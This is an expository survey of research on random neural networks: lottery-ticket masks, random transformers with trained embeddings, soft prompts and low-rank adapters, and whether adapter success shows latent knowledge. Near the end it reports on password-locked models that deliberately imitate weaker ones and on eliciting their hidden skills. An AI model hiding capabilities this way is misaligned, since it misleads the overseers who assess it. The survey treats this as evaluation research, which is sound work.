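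For a target with l layers of width d, whose weight matrices have norm at most 1, the random network needs 2l layers and a width of about a constant times d · log(dl/ε). The earlier proof needed a width of about d⁵l²/ε². If the target is 100 units wide, d⁵ alone is ten billion, while d · log₂(d) is about 660. "Logarithmic over-parameterization" refers to this saving. The theorem also covers all targets of a given shape at once, so one random network has a suitable mask for each of them. This affects what it could mean to say that the network "contains" a solution.

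Pensia and colleagues tried the construction on a trained MNIST network with 397,000 weights and 97.19% accuracy. For each weight, they used a solver to choose the best subset of about 21 random numbers. The rebuilt network, which used 3.7 million random numbers, had the same accuracy. Finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores and required having the trained weights in advance.

### Attention layers and limited precision

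Later proofs extended the result to other architectures. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) proves it for attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word draws on each other word. Attention multiplies one word's numbers by a "query" matrix and another's by a "key" matrix, then compares the results. No ReLU or similar function comes between the two matrices, so they act as a single merged matrix. Masks on a random query matrix and a random key matrix can therefore approximate the merged matrix of any target, with no extra layers. The same approach works for the two matrices that produce the attention layer's output.

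The required width again grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy needed. In a small synthetic test, the error was about 0.8 · e^(−0.06n), where n is the width of the random query and key vectors, so adding about 12 dimensions halved it. Otsuka and colleagues extend the theorem to whole transformers, but only those without normalization layers, which practical transformers have.

They also ran edge-popup on randomly initialized GPT-2 models with the normal architecture. Making the random query and key weights about 2.8 times larger, based on the proof, noticeably lowered the masked models' loss. The results of bias-only training also depended on the scale of the random weights, so the scale of a random base can determine whether a restricted method appears to work.

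In *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) account for the limited precision with which computers store weights. They draw the random weights from an evenly spaced grid and show that a similar logarithmic width is enough. If the target's weights lie on the same grid, a mask can reproduce the target exactly.

### Finding the mask

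None of these theorems provides a practical way to find the mask. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every dataset. Edge-popup isn't guaranteed to find the best mask, but it works reasonably well on the image and text tasks people have tried.

Edge-popup also depends on choosing k well. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) tested it on small pictures of clothing, using a random network with three hidden layers of 256 units and 5,000 training images. Edge-popup reached 77.7% accuracy when it removed 90% of the weights, but only 60.6% when it removed 95%. Random masks scored between 9% and 12%, about the same as guessing, so the accuracy depends on which weights the mask keeps, not just how many.

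Their alternative gives each layer as many dummy scores as it has weights and keeps the top half of the combined list. Dummy scores have no effect on the network, so the number of weights a layer keeps depends on how many of its real scores make the top half. With a cutoff stricter than one half, the method reached 78.0% with 90% of the weights removed. Edge-popup does almost as well with the same share removed, so the method's main advantage is that nobody has to guess a good k for each layer.

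As with scales and shifts, the score of a masked random base is only a lower limit on what masking can achieve, because the same network could contain a much better mask.

### How much a mask stores

A mask over N weights has 2^N possible settings, so it can store up to N bits. If it has to keep a fraction k of the weights, the limit falls to N · H(k), where

H(k) = −k · log₂(k) − (1 − k) · log₂(1 − k)

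H(k) is 1 when the mask keeps half the weights, 0.88 when it keeps 30% and 0.08 when it keeps 1%. The mask that matched ResNet-34 on ImageNet can therefore hold about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. The signed mask that kept only 0.6% of a 4.3-million-weight network holds at most about 250,000 bits, including the signs.

A mask can hold more information than other small trained components. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, a mask can store 589,824 bits, three times as many as a rank-8 LoRA with 16-bit parameters. A mask can also hold more information than the training labels. In the clothing experiment, a mask that removes 90% of the weights can store about 157,000 bits, while the labels of the 5,000 training images take fewer than 17,000. The mask could therefore have memorized every label, but its accuracy on new images shows that it did more than that.

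Pensia and colleagues use the same kind of counting argument to show that their logarithmic width is close to the best possible for networks with few layers. A random network that can approximate every linear function with d inputs, d outputs and norm at most 1 to within ε needs different masks for any two functions too far apart to share an approximation. It therefore needs at least on the order of d² · log(1/ε) weights, whatever distribution they are drawn from. The mask has to contain the information that picks out one function, because the random weights are the same for all of them.

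Zhou and colleagues note that a masked network takes little space to store, because the mask and the random seed are enough to rebuild it. The seed can be chosen before anyone has thought of the task. *LotteryCodec* (2025) compresses an image by searching a random network for a subnetwork that represents it.

Edge-popup trains a real-valued score for each of the 69 million weights in Wide ResNet-50. It therefore adjusts as many numbers as ordinary training would, although the final mask contains only one bit per weight. When researchers apply a mask to a pretrained model to look for hidden abilities, the surviving weights keep their original values, but training may still have set separately whether each weight in the network was kept or removed.

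## What can embeddings, soft prompts and low-rank adapters achieve on a random transformer?

A transformer turns each token (a word, part of a word or other symbol) into an embedding and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, followed by a feed-forward part that processes each position separately. A matrix called the unembedding then turns the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. Masks and LoRA change the layers, while trained embeddings and soft prompts change only their input.

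### Training only the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze every layer of a transformer at its random starting values. They trained the token embeddings, the unembedding and the positional embeddings, which tell the network where each token stands in the sequence. They tried four tasks:

- Modular addition: add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199.
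- Needle in a haystack: read a list of up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then give the value that followed a particular marker.
- Decimal addition: add two ten-digit numbers digit by digit, with the digits in reverse order.
- Parenthesis balancing: decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is properly matched.

The main network had two layers and a width of 1,024 (the number of values representing each token). Its frozen layers had 25.2 million parameters, while the trained tables had between 90,000 and 627,000, depending on how many symbols and positions the task needed. The results table gives median accuracy over ten runs.

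| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Random, width 1,024, only unembedding trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The wide random transformer solved every task. A fully trained LSTM (an older recurrent design) of the same width got only 53% on decimal addition. The parenthesis scores below 100% are less impressive than they look, because Zhong and Andreas got 97.3% from a transformer that used a plain running sum in place of attention.

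Training only the unembedding of a transformer corresponds to training only the last layer of an image classifier, and it failed in much the same way. On modular addition, the network got 48% of the training sums right by memorizing them, but only 0.4% of new sums, which is no better than guessing among 199 answers.

In the successful network, the trained embeddings of the 199 numbers form circles, like the marks on a clock face. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the sum wraps around at 199 automatically. Randomly drawn embeddings have no such order, so the embedding of 57 is no closer to that of 58 than to any other, and training the unembedding can't make up for this.

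The other tasks depended on different parts of the tables. When the unembedding was frozen and the token and positional embeddings were trained, the network still reached 100% accuracy on three tasks but only 1.2% on modular sums it had not seen in training. Freezing only the positional embeddings cut accuracy on decimal addition to 48.5%, probably because the network has to line up digits that are far apart.

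On the needle task, the random attention layers produced a pattern very similar to the induction heads that fully trained transformers develop, although no attention weight had changed. In the first layer, each value attends to the marker before it, and in the second, the final marker attends to the value that belongs to it. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the ability is already present in the random network and only needs a suitable encoding.

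### Why the random network has to be wide

At width 16, the random transformer reached 1.3% accuracy on modular addition, while a fully trained one reached 97.2%. A width of 16 is therefore nearly enough for the task itself, so the random transformer needs the extra width for some other reason.

Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. A random layer of width 1,024 acts differently in each direction of a 1,024-dimensional space, and most of what it does is useless for addition. Training the embeddings steers the inputs into a few directions in which the layer happens to compute something useful. A wider layer provides more directions to select from.

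To test this, they measured how much of the variation in the network's activations falls along its ten main directions. If the variation were spread evenly over 1,024 directions, ten of them would account for about 1%. In the random network trained on modular addition, they accounted for 73% at the embeddings, 64% after the first layer and 45% after the second. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3%, so the main directions each combine many neurons. The solution therefore differs from a supermask, which selects a small subnetwork.

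It also helps that these tasks need very little working memory. One can check whether parentheses are balanced by keeping a running count that goes up at each opening parenthesis and down at each closing one. The string is balanced if the count ends at zero and never drops below it. Zhong and Andreas sketch such constructions for all four tasks, and the number of dimensions each needs doesn't grow with input length, with six being enough for modular addition.

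They then looked for where this stops working. They generated small target transformers, also with random weights but scaled up so that their outputs varied more, and trained the embeddings of a different random transformer to imitate each one. Imitation worked for very narrow targets, but the error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32, even though the widest imitators had 512 dimensions. A random transformer seems able to carry out a computation only if the computation is much narrower than the transformer itself.

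### A soft prompt that holds the training examples

A soft prompt has even less access to the network than a trained embedding table, since it can't change how the network reads the actual input. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that it can still make a random attention layer compute almost any reasonably smooth function. They do this by making the layer imitate kernel regression, an old statistical method that predicts the value at a new point by averaging the known answers, with nearby points counting more. For known points x₁ to xₙ with answers y₁ to yₙ, the prediction at x is

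Σ yᵢ · exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²) / Σ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²)

where h, the bandwidth, sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance.

Attention is also a weighted average. The layer compares the input x with each prompt vector pᵢ, computes a score s(x, pᵢ), and returns

Σ v(pᵢ) · exp(s(x, pᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(x, pᵢ))

where v(pᵢ) is a number that the layer's random weights extract from pᵢ. The two formulas agree if v(pᵢ) equals yᵢ and the exponents match. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

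−|x − xᵢ|²/2h² = −|x|²/2h² + x·xᵢ/h² − |xᵢ|²/2h²

The term with |x|² is the same for every known point, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. What remains is a multiple of x plus a constant, and the attention score has the same form: s(x, pᵢ) = x·(Apᵢ) + b·pᵢ, where the matrix A and the list b come from the random weights. Each prompt vector therefore has to satisfy

Apᵢ = xᵢ/h²

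b·pᵢ = −|xᵢ|²/2h² + β

c·pᵢ = yᵢ

where c is the list of random weights that produces v(pᵢ). The constant β deals with a nuisance. The input also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term to the average, and raising every prompt score by β makes that term smaller by a factor of about e^β.

If x has d coordinates, these are d + 2 linear equations in the entries of pᵢ. In Hsu and Lai's experiments, x had three coordinates and the network was 256 wide, which gives five equations in 256 unknowns. A solution exists whenever the rows of random numbers are linearly independent, which happens with probability 1 when the weights are drawn from a normal distribution.

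Each prompt vector stores one example, a location and the answer there. The random layer computes the exponentials and the average, as any softmax attention layer does regardless of its weights. A different prompt makes the same layer compute a different function, so all the information about the function is in the prompt.

This requires a long prompt made of large numbers. For functions that don't change too steeply, the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of prompt vectors and d is now the number of dimensions in which the data vary. Halving the squared error takes four times as many vectors if d is 2, and 64 times as many if d is 10. The vectors also get longer, because a more precise average needs a smaller h, and h² is in the denominator. With d = 2, the bound on their length grows with the square root of n.

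The theorem covers a single attention layer that reads one input point and has no feed-forward parts, shortcut connections or normalization. Normalization could be an obstacle, since it rescales vectors and the construction relies on their size. Hsu and Lai leave open whether the theorem extends beyond this case.

The theorem is also about which prompts exist, not whether training can find them. Hsu and Lai's experiments used noisy samples of a function on a sphere. When only the attention weights were random, a trained prompt worked slightly better than one computed from the formula. When the embedding and output layer were random as well, the formula still worked, but training produced nothing useful. They attribute this to the scale of the weights, which made the attention scores too large for gradient-based training. The failure of training on that network therefore did not show that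 no prompt would work.

Training succeeds in other cases. Wang and Lin (2025) report in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* that randomly initialized transformers can memorize finite datasets when only a prompt is trained, and that shorter prompts are enough when the data have a simple low-rank structure. They also prove that a transformer of constant size can memorize n input–output pairs with a prompt of about √(nN) vectors, where N is the sequence length. For 10,000 pairs of length 16, that is about 400 vectors, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

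In practice, prompts store much less than other trained components. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* trained 190 prompt vectors on a small pretrained model to memorize random sequences and measured 0.19 bits per trained parameter, about a sixteenth of what a LoRA adapter of the same size stored. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that prompt tuning has limited memory in every transformer, pretrained or not.

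### How much rank a random base needs

For LoRA, the corresponding question is how large the rank has to be. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, answer it for plain ReLU networks in which every layer has the same width. If the biases can be trained too, adapters can turn a random frozen network into an exact copy of a smaller target network, with probability 1, as soon as

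rank ≥ width × (depth of target / depth of frozen network)

Suppose the frozen network has 8 layers of width 64 and the target has 2 layers of the same width. The formula gives 64 × 2/8 = 16.

The proof assigns four frozen layers to each target layer. Very high biases keep the ReLUs in the first three switched on for every input, as in the theorem of Giannou and colleagues, so the four weight matrices multiply into one. With random weights, this product differs from the target's matrix in all 64 directions. Each rank-16 adapter can correct 16 of them, so four adapters can correct all 64.

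The adapters in this example have 8 × 2 × 64 × 16 = 16,384 parameters, half as many as the 32,768 frozen weights but twice as many as the 8,192 weights of the target. That is more than enough to encode the whole target, so it's not surprising that the base doesn't need to contain any of it.

By the same theorem, if earlier training had brought each product of four frozen matrices so close to its target that the two differed in only 20 directions, rank 5 would be enough. The adapters would then hold 5,120 numbers, too few to specify a typical target from scratch. An adapter's size can therefore be evidence about the base, but only when compared with the size of the smallest network that does the task. Comparing it with the size of the base, as people usually do when they say they trained "only 1% of the parameters", doesn't provide that evidence. For most real tasks, nobody knows the size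 of the smallest network, and most tasks don't require matching a target exactly.

Zeng and Lee checked the formula on networks of width 16 that were twice as deep as their targets. At the predicted rank of 8, the error was close to zero. In networks without ReLUs, a frozen network pretrained on the target's own data reached near-zero error at a lower rank than a random one did.

Their result for transformers is weaker. Adapters on the attention matrices, plus a few elsewhere, can turn one transformer into any other of the same size if the rank is half the width and the transformers have no shortcut connections. But at width 768, each adapter would need rank 384 and therefore 589,824 parameters, as many as the matrix it modifies.

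Zeng and Lee also prove that training only the later layers of a random network is much weaker than adding adapters throughout. Even if every layer except the first is trained, the network can't exactly reproduce a typical one-layer target, because later layers can't recover what the random first layer has discarded. This is the folding problem that Mudrakarta and colleagues described.

### Low-rank adapters on random networks in practice

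The most extensive experiments come from Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*. They replace each frozen matrix with a random matrix W and compute βWx + (α/r)BAx, where r is the rank, α is a fixed constant and β is one trained number per layer that scales the random part. They also train the output layer and, in language models, the token embeddings.

The table shows the tasks on which the base really was random, except for language and control tasks. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

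| Task | Rank | Share of parameters trained | Random base with adapters | Fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8 | 3.65% | 96.8% | about 98% |
| Deaths in intensive care (AUROC) | 1 | 3.7% | 0.832 | 0.836 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16 | 38.3% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Molecules active against HIV (AUROC) | 16 | 10.9% | 0.756 | 0.776 |
| Subject of a research paper | 32 | 35.6% | 70.1% | 71.9% |

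These networks are not transformers, but Hazan and colleagues also tested a small transformer that learns to control a simulated running robot from recorded examples. At rank 32, with 37.5% of the parameters trained, its error was 0.0271, compared with 0.0272 for the fully trained version.

Training more than a third of a network's parameters is no longer very restricted fine-tuning, and the results with the smallest trained shares come from easy tasks or oversized networks. The hospital network is one of the oversized ones. When Hazan and colleagues shrank its main dimensions to an eighth, a rank-1 adapter reached only 0.778, and it took rank 4 to get back to 0.829. They propose that the smallest sufficient rank measures how complex a task is, but here that rank changed with the size of the base network while the task stayed the same.

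On the digits, even the random base was unnecessary. A rank-8 network still got 96.3% with every frozen weight set to zero, which leaves only the adapters, biases and output layer. Drawing the frozen weights from 22 distributions, including ones with only two possible values, changed the average rank-8 score by less than a third of a percentage point.

The adapters do adjust to the random base they are trained on, though. When Hazan and colleagues kept redrawing the frozen weights during training, with four different draws for every batch, rank-8 accuracy on the digits fell from 96.8% to 56.3%. They also trained one adapter on three different random bases at once, assigning three digits to each base. The adapter then recognized 1, 2 and 3 on the first base, 4, 5 and 6 on the second, and 7, 8 and 9 on the third, with 97–99% accuracy on the assigned digits. Swapping the base changed which task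 the network performed, even though no base contained information about digits.

The final values of β were always above zero, which Hazan and colleagues take as further evidence that training uses the random weights. This evidence is weaker, because β starts at 1 and ended at about 0.9 in several networks, which could simply mean that changing it did little to reduce the loss.

The abstract overstates the result in claiming that random bases with adapters recover 96–100% of fully trained performance on nine benchmarks. Two of the nine, recognizing flower species and judging whether film reviews are positive, used pretrained bases, according to the caption of the main results table. With a random base, accuracy on the flowers was about 40 percentage points lower. A third benchmark, modeling Wikipedia text, showed a large gap.

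### Facts, fluent text and narrow networks

Storing arbitrary facts is hard for a random transformer with trained embeddings. Zhong and Andreas tested this on two-layer transformers of width 128. They took every pair made of one number from each of two sets of 512 and gave it a random value, which makes 262,144 associations of 9 bits each. No rule links the pairs to their values, so a network can only memorize them.

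| | Associations recalled | Trained parameters | Bits stored per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 80.5% | 659,584 | 2.88 |
| Random, embeddings trained | 4.5% | 262,784 | 0.41 |

The random network has fewer trained parameters, but that explains little of the difference, since each one also stores only a seventh as much. This is partly because each number takes part in 512 associations but has only one embedding, and the layers that would normally combine two numbers into a specific answer are frozen. LoRA adapters, which modify the layers, can store several times as much per parameter on a random base if its output scale can be trained, so the limit doesn't apply to all methods on random bases.

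Zhong and Andreas tested language, which requires both facts and rules, by training on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. A fully trained transformer reached a loss of 1.35, about as uncertain as choosing among four equally likely tokens. A random transformer of width 512, with about 10 million trained embedding parameters, reached 2.64, equivalent to about 14 tokens. A fully trained network of width 32 with only 0.7 million parameters did about as well as the random one. Adding random layers didn't help, and two layers did better than four.

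The random network's stories are mostly grammatical and stay on topic, but they make little sense. In one, a boy "saw a loud noise coming from the tower." The network had learned some grammar and which words tend to go together, but it could barely keep track of events.

Hazan and colleagues found a similar shortfall at a much larger scale when they trained models of five sizes on one pass through Wikipedia text. The losses at rank 8 are shown below (lower is better).

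| Total parameters | Random base with adapters | Fully trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 5.639 | 5.007 | 0.63 |
| 30 million | 4.681 | 3.757 | 0.92 |
| 300 million | 4.191 | 3.252 | 0.94 |
| 600 million | 4.058 | 3.185 | 0.87 |
| 900 million | 3.950 | 3.156 | 0.79 |

Hazan and colleagues stress that the gap shrinks as models grow beyond 300 million parameters, and suggest that it may close at larger sizes. Three data points are weak evidence for that, and at 900 million parameters the random model still had a perplexity of about 52, compared with 23 for the fully trained one.

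They also argue that a large random base makes each trained parameter more useful, because the 900-million-parameter model with 3.6 million adapter parameters easily beat a fully trained 3-million-parameter model. But the 3.6 million doesn't include the trained token embeddings. Judging by the file sizes they report, the large model has more than 50 million trained parameters, most of them embeddings. The fully trained 30-million-parameter model has far fewer and reached a lower loss, 3.757 against 3.950. Frankle and colleagues found the same advantage for small, fully trained image classifiers.

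Language models can perform much better when less of the transformer is frozen. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) studies transformers whose attention is random and frozen. Hsu and Lai summarize its finding as competitive performance on language modeling, so random attention alone needn't make a language model bad. Zhong and Andreas, and Hazan and colleagues, got their poor results with networks whose feed-forward weights were also frozen at random values.

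Width limits random transformers even on tasks that need no facts. A random transformer solves the addition task perfectly at width 1,024 but can barely do it at width 16, where ordinary training still gets 97%. Someone who ran the control only on the narrow network would greatly underestimate what trained embeddings can do.

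## Why is adapter success alone not evidence of latent knowledge?

Random networks can solve real tasks with a small trained part, so something must be wrong with the step from an adapter's success to latent knowledge. Written out, the argument is:

1. The trained part is too small to hold a solution to the task.
2. With the trained part added, the network solves the task.
3. Therefore the base already held the solution.

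Inferring latent knowledge from an adapter's success depends on a premise that people seldom state, which is that the adapter is too small to hold a solution itself. If it has room for one, its success is no reason to look for a solution in the base model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, cite more than a dozen papers showing that fine-tuning works with few trained parameters. They explain that such results can seem to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns most of its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings out that knowledge.

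### Are 8,300 numbers too few?

Frankle and colleagues trained only the 8,300 scales and shifts of a randomly initialized ResNet-110 and reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 32 bits each, those parameters take up about 266,000 bits. Each ten-class label takes log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 training labels take about 166,000 bits. In principle, the trained parameters could store every training label and have about 100,000 bits left over.

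This count shows that 8,300 numbers could encode 50,000 answers, but not that the network stored them. A tiny change to a scale barely affects the output, so most of its 32 bits carry no useful information. Donoway and colleagues describe the full bit-length as an upper limit that parameters rarely approach.

A more realistic figure is two or three usable bits per parameter, roughly what researchers have measured in fully trained transformers. If that figure also applies to scales and shifts, the trained part can hold between 17,000 and 25,000 bits, at most 15% of what is needed to store the labels, so the network can't have memorized them all. But a rule can be much shorter than the list of answers it produces. Listing whether each of the first million whole numbers is odd or even takes a million bits, but one line of code can generate the whole list. Premise 1 is about the shortest solution,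 and nobody knows how short that is for recognizing photographs.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues give this a precise form. For a task T and a chosen score, they define

C(T) = length of the shortest self-contained program that reaches the score

C(T | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches it with access to the weights θ

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

The information that a model's weights contain about a task is the amount by which access to the model shortens the shortest program that performs the task. If that program takes a million bits on its own and 5,000 bits when it can use the model, the model contains 995,000 bits about the task. An adapter counts as part of the program that uses the model.

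Premise 1 is then the claim that C(T) is larger than the trained part. Showing that would support a modest version of the conclusion, because the base would have to make up the difference. But no general method can compute C(T), and any working program gives only an upper bound on it, whereas premise 1 needs a lower bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they can't measure I(T; θ) for this reason, and they estimate only C(T | θ).

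A successful random base gives an upper limit on C(T), which can refute premise 1. Frankle and colleagues point out that their whole network can be stored as a random seed plus the trained scales and shifts. (Each feature's μ and σ can be merged into its γ and β after training, leaving two numbers per feature.) A seed, a short script and 33 kilobytes of trained numbers therefore make a complete program that gets 69.5% on CIFAR-10, if we follow Vergara-Browne and colleagues in not counting standard software libraries. A trained part of that size is therefore large enough to hold a 69.5% solution, whatever the base.

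A random base contains almost no information about any task. A program that uses the random weights could generate them itself, so I(T; θ) can't exceed the combined length of the seed and the code that generates the weights.

Failure on a random base can make premise 1 much easier to believe, but it doesn't prove it, since a short solution might exist in some other form. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a 4,358-bit program to raise the accuracy of Olmo3-32B, a pretrained language model, from below 30% to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. The program is 545 bytes, about as long as a short paragraph. On a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B, a smaller model in the same family, their best method scored 1.1%. It is hard to see how 545 bytes could hold a solution to word problems in English, though nobody has proved that they can't.

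By this measure, an update that looks small can be very large. Other researchers compressed a fine-tuning update to about one bit per model parameter and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that for a 3-billion-parameter model this is still 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the largest dataset they trained on.

Even if the trained part is too small to solve the task alone, the rest of the solution could come from the base's architecture rather than from what the base learned. A convolutional network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image, and attention computes weighted averages. Both properties are useful for many tasks, and untrained networks have them too. The control uses the same architecture for the pretrained and randomly initialized bases so that the architecture's contribution isn't mistaken for learned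 knowledge.

### How much should success change anyone's mind?

The control can also help when premise 1 is uncertain. Let K stand for "the base has latent knowledge of the task" and S for "the adapter succeeds". Bayes' rule gives

odds of K after success = odds of K before × P(S | K) / P(S | not K)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The table shows how it changes a prior probability of 50% or 10% for K.

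| Chance of success with latent knowledge | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 11% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% | 68% |

The adapter does equally well in every row, but the rows differ in how often an adapter would succeed without latent knowledge. An experiment on the pretrained base model alone can't measure that rate.

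Random bases give an imperfect estimate of how often an adapter succeeds when the model doesn't already know the task. The most obvious problem is that experimenters usually try only a few. If random bases succeeded 25% of the time, ten in a row would still fail about 6% of the time. At that 25% rate, the likelihood ratio is 3.8, so an adapter's success raises a 50% probability that the model already knew the task to only 79%, not the 95% that someone might infer from ten failures.

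More importantly, a random base has no knowledge at all, whereas "not K" only means that the base doesn't know this task. A pretrained image network that has never seen a bird may still detect edges and textures, which would help it learn to recognize birds. The success rate on a random base will therefore tend to underestimate the chance of success without latent knowledge of the task, which makes success look like stronger evidence than it is. It can also overestimate that chance if pretraining has left the base unusually hard to adapt.

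The estimate also depends on what counts as success. The random ResNet-110 easily exceeds 60% on CIFAR-10 but falls far short of 90%, so 60% from a pretrained base would be unremarkable, while 90% would be impressive. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, a random Olmo3-7B reached 26.6%. An adapter that got a pretrained model to 25% would therefore not be evidence of latent knowledge, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues got theirs to 68.5%.

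The other number in the ratio, the chance that an adapter succeeds when the model has latent knowledge, also needs an estimate. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues provide one. Each model imitates a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password, and the experimenters tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When the models had to explain mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference answers never matched their performance with the password.

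Elicitation usually works when the base model has the skill, but not always, so a failed adapter doesn't show that the skill is missing. Success after one demonstration is much stronger evidence of latent knowledge than success after fifty thousand, because a randomly initialized model could hardly learn to program from one solved problem.

### Can a random transformer already add?

When Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings of a random transformer, it learned to add. They concluded that "the randomly initialized model can already perform the target task" and only needs a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs. If so, the control compares two bases that both have the ability, although the random one has so far been treated as lacking it.

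A good argument for this view is that an embedding table has one entry for 57, and that entry is the same whichever number comes next. The table can't add 57 to another number, so the frozen random layers must combine them. A random transformer of width 16 almost completely fails at the same task, so success isn't automatic, and the result does show something about wide transformers.

The same reasoning would attribute latent knowledge to a model that can't have had it. In the memorization test, the random transformer recalled nearly 12,000 arbitrary associations, where guessing would get about 500. Its frozen layers produced the right answers with a suitable encoding, but it can't have contained the associations beforehand. Zhong and Andreas say that the embeddings have to specify the function in this task.

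Suppose someone shuffles the names of the 199 numbers in the addition task, so that "2 plus 2" might come out as 71. The random transformer would learn this shuffled arithmetic just as well, because its embeddings start out random and nothing distinguishes one name from another. If it can already add, it can also already do every shuffled version, and in nearly all of them 2 plus 2 isn't 4. Knowledge of arithmetic should favor the correct answers, so a language model that has this knowledge and keeps its pretrained embeddings should learn the ordinary addition table more easily than a shuffled one.

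### Reachable, cheap to reach, or trained in

Much of the disagreement comes from using "already there" for different things:

- **Reachable:** some setting of the trained part makes the base solve the task.
- **Cheap to reach:** the setting takes far fewer bits than a self-contained solution would, and training can find it from a modest amount of data.
- **Trained in:** earlier training put the solution into the base.

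Zhong and Andreas show that addition is reachable in a wide random transformer. People who say that an adapter revealed latent knowledge usually mean that the model learned the solution during earlier training, and their evidence is that the solution was easy to reach. A few hard cases show that a solution can have one of these properties without the other.

| Case | Reachable | Cheap to reach | Trained in |
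|---|---|---|---|
| Supermask in a random network | Yes | No | No |
| Random transformer that learns to add | Yes | No | No |
| Random codebook with a learned key | Yes | No | No |
| Password-locked model | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The supermask that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet can hold about 61 million bits, and finding it required training on the full dataset. Pensia and colleagues' theorem implies that the same wide random network has one mask that matches a network that recognizes dogs and another that matches a network that labels every dog a cat. If having a suitable mask counted as knowledge, the random network would know both that a picture shows a dog and that it doesn't.

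The rule for addition fits in one line of code, but the randomly initialized transformer that learned it has roughly 400,000 trained parameters in its embedding and unembedding tables.

The codebook is a simpler version of the same situation. Suppose it lists 8.4 million random strings of 20 bits. Almost any 20-bit message appears in it, so a key that gives the right line number recovers the message. But the line number takes 23 bits to write, three more than the message itself, and all the information about which message to send is in the key.

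An adapter can need its base even if the base has learned nothing, as Hazan and colleagues' adapters needed their random base weights. Adapters often fail when someone removes or replaces their base, but this doesn't prove that the base contained part of the solution.

A password-locked model already has the skill in its base, and a small change brings it out. If a model has a thousand skills and training only has to select one, ten bits are enough. Donoway and colleagues note that a single example can select the skill if it rules out all the others.

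The abilities a change brings out can be even more informative than the size of the change. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations from only one of the two. Performance on the other usually recovered as well. Worked mathematics problems contain little about how to program, so the programming skill must have come from the base model. An adapter that improves abilities its training data couldn't have taught is therefore good evidence of latent knowledge, even without a random-initialization control.

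The amount of data needed to unlock a trained-in skill depends on how the skill was hidden. In a small synthetic task, Greenblatt and colleagues compared transformers that learned the skill first and the lock later with transformers trained in the locked state from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

A short change can also be practically impossible to find. Suppose a model's weights contained a skill encrypted with a 128-bit key. The key is short, but no realistic amount of fine-tuning would find it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, so by their definition the weights would still contain the skill. A developer worried about misuse would care more about whether anyone could extract the skill.

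### The rock that does sums

Philosophers had a similar argument about when a physical object carries out a computation. An early answer was that the object's states must correspond to the steps of the computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam objected that this is far too easy to satisfy, and John Searle made a similar objection in 1992. Suppose someone records the state of a rock at four successive moments as it warms in the sun, then labels those states as the four steps of a sum. By this standard the rock has done the sum, even though the person who wrote the labels had to work it out first.

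*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this argument to a theorem from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). According to the theorem, researchers can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task if they may translate the network's internal states in any reversible way. The proof needs further assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

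Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that can't do the task at all. The task was to read a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. They trained a reversible network to translate a language model's internal state into new coordinates, with one block reserved for that order. They then replaced the block with its value from another sentence, translated the state back, and checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm predicts. In randomly initialized models, the answer changed as predicted 100% of the time.

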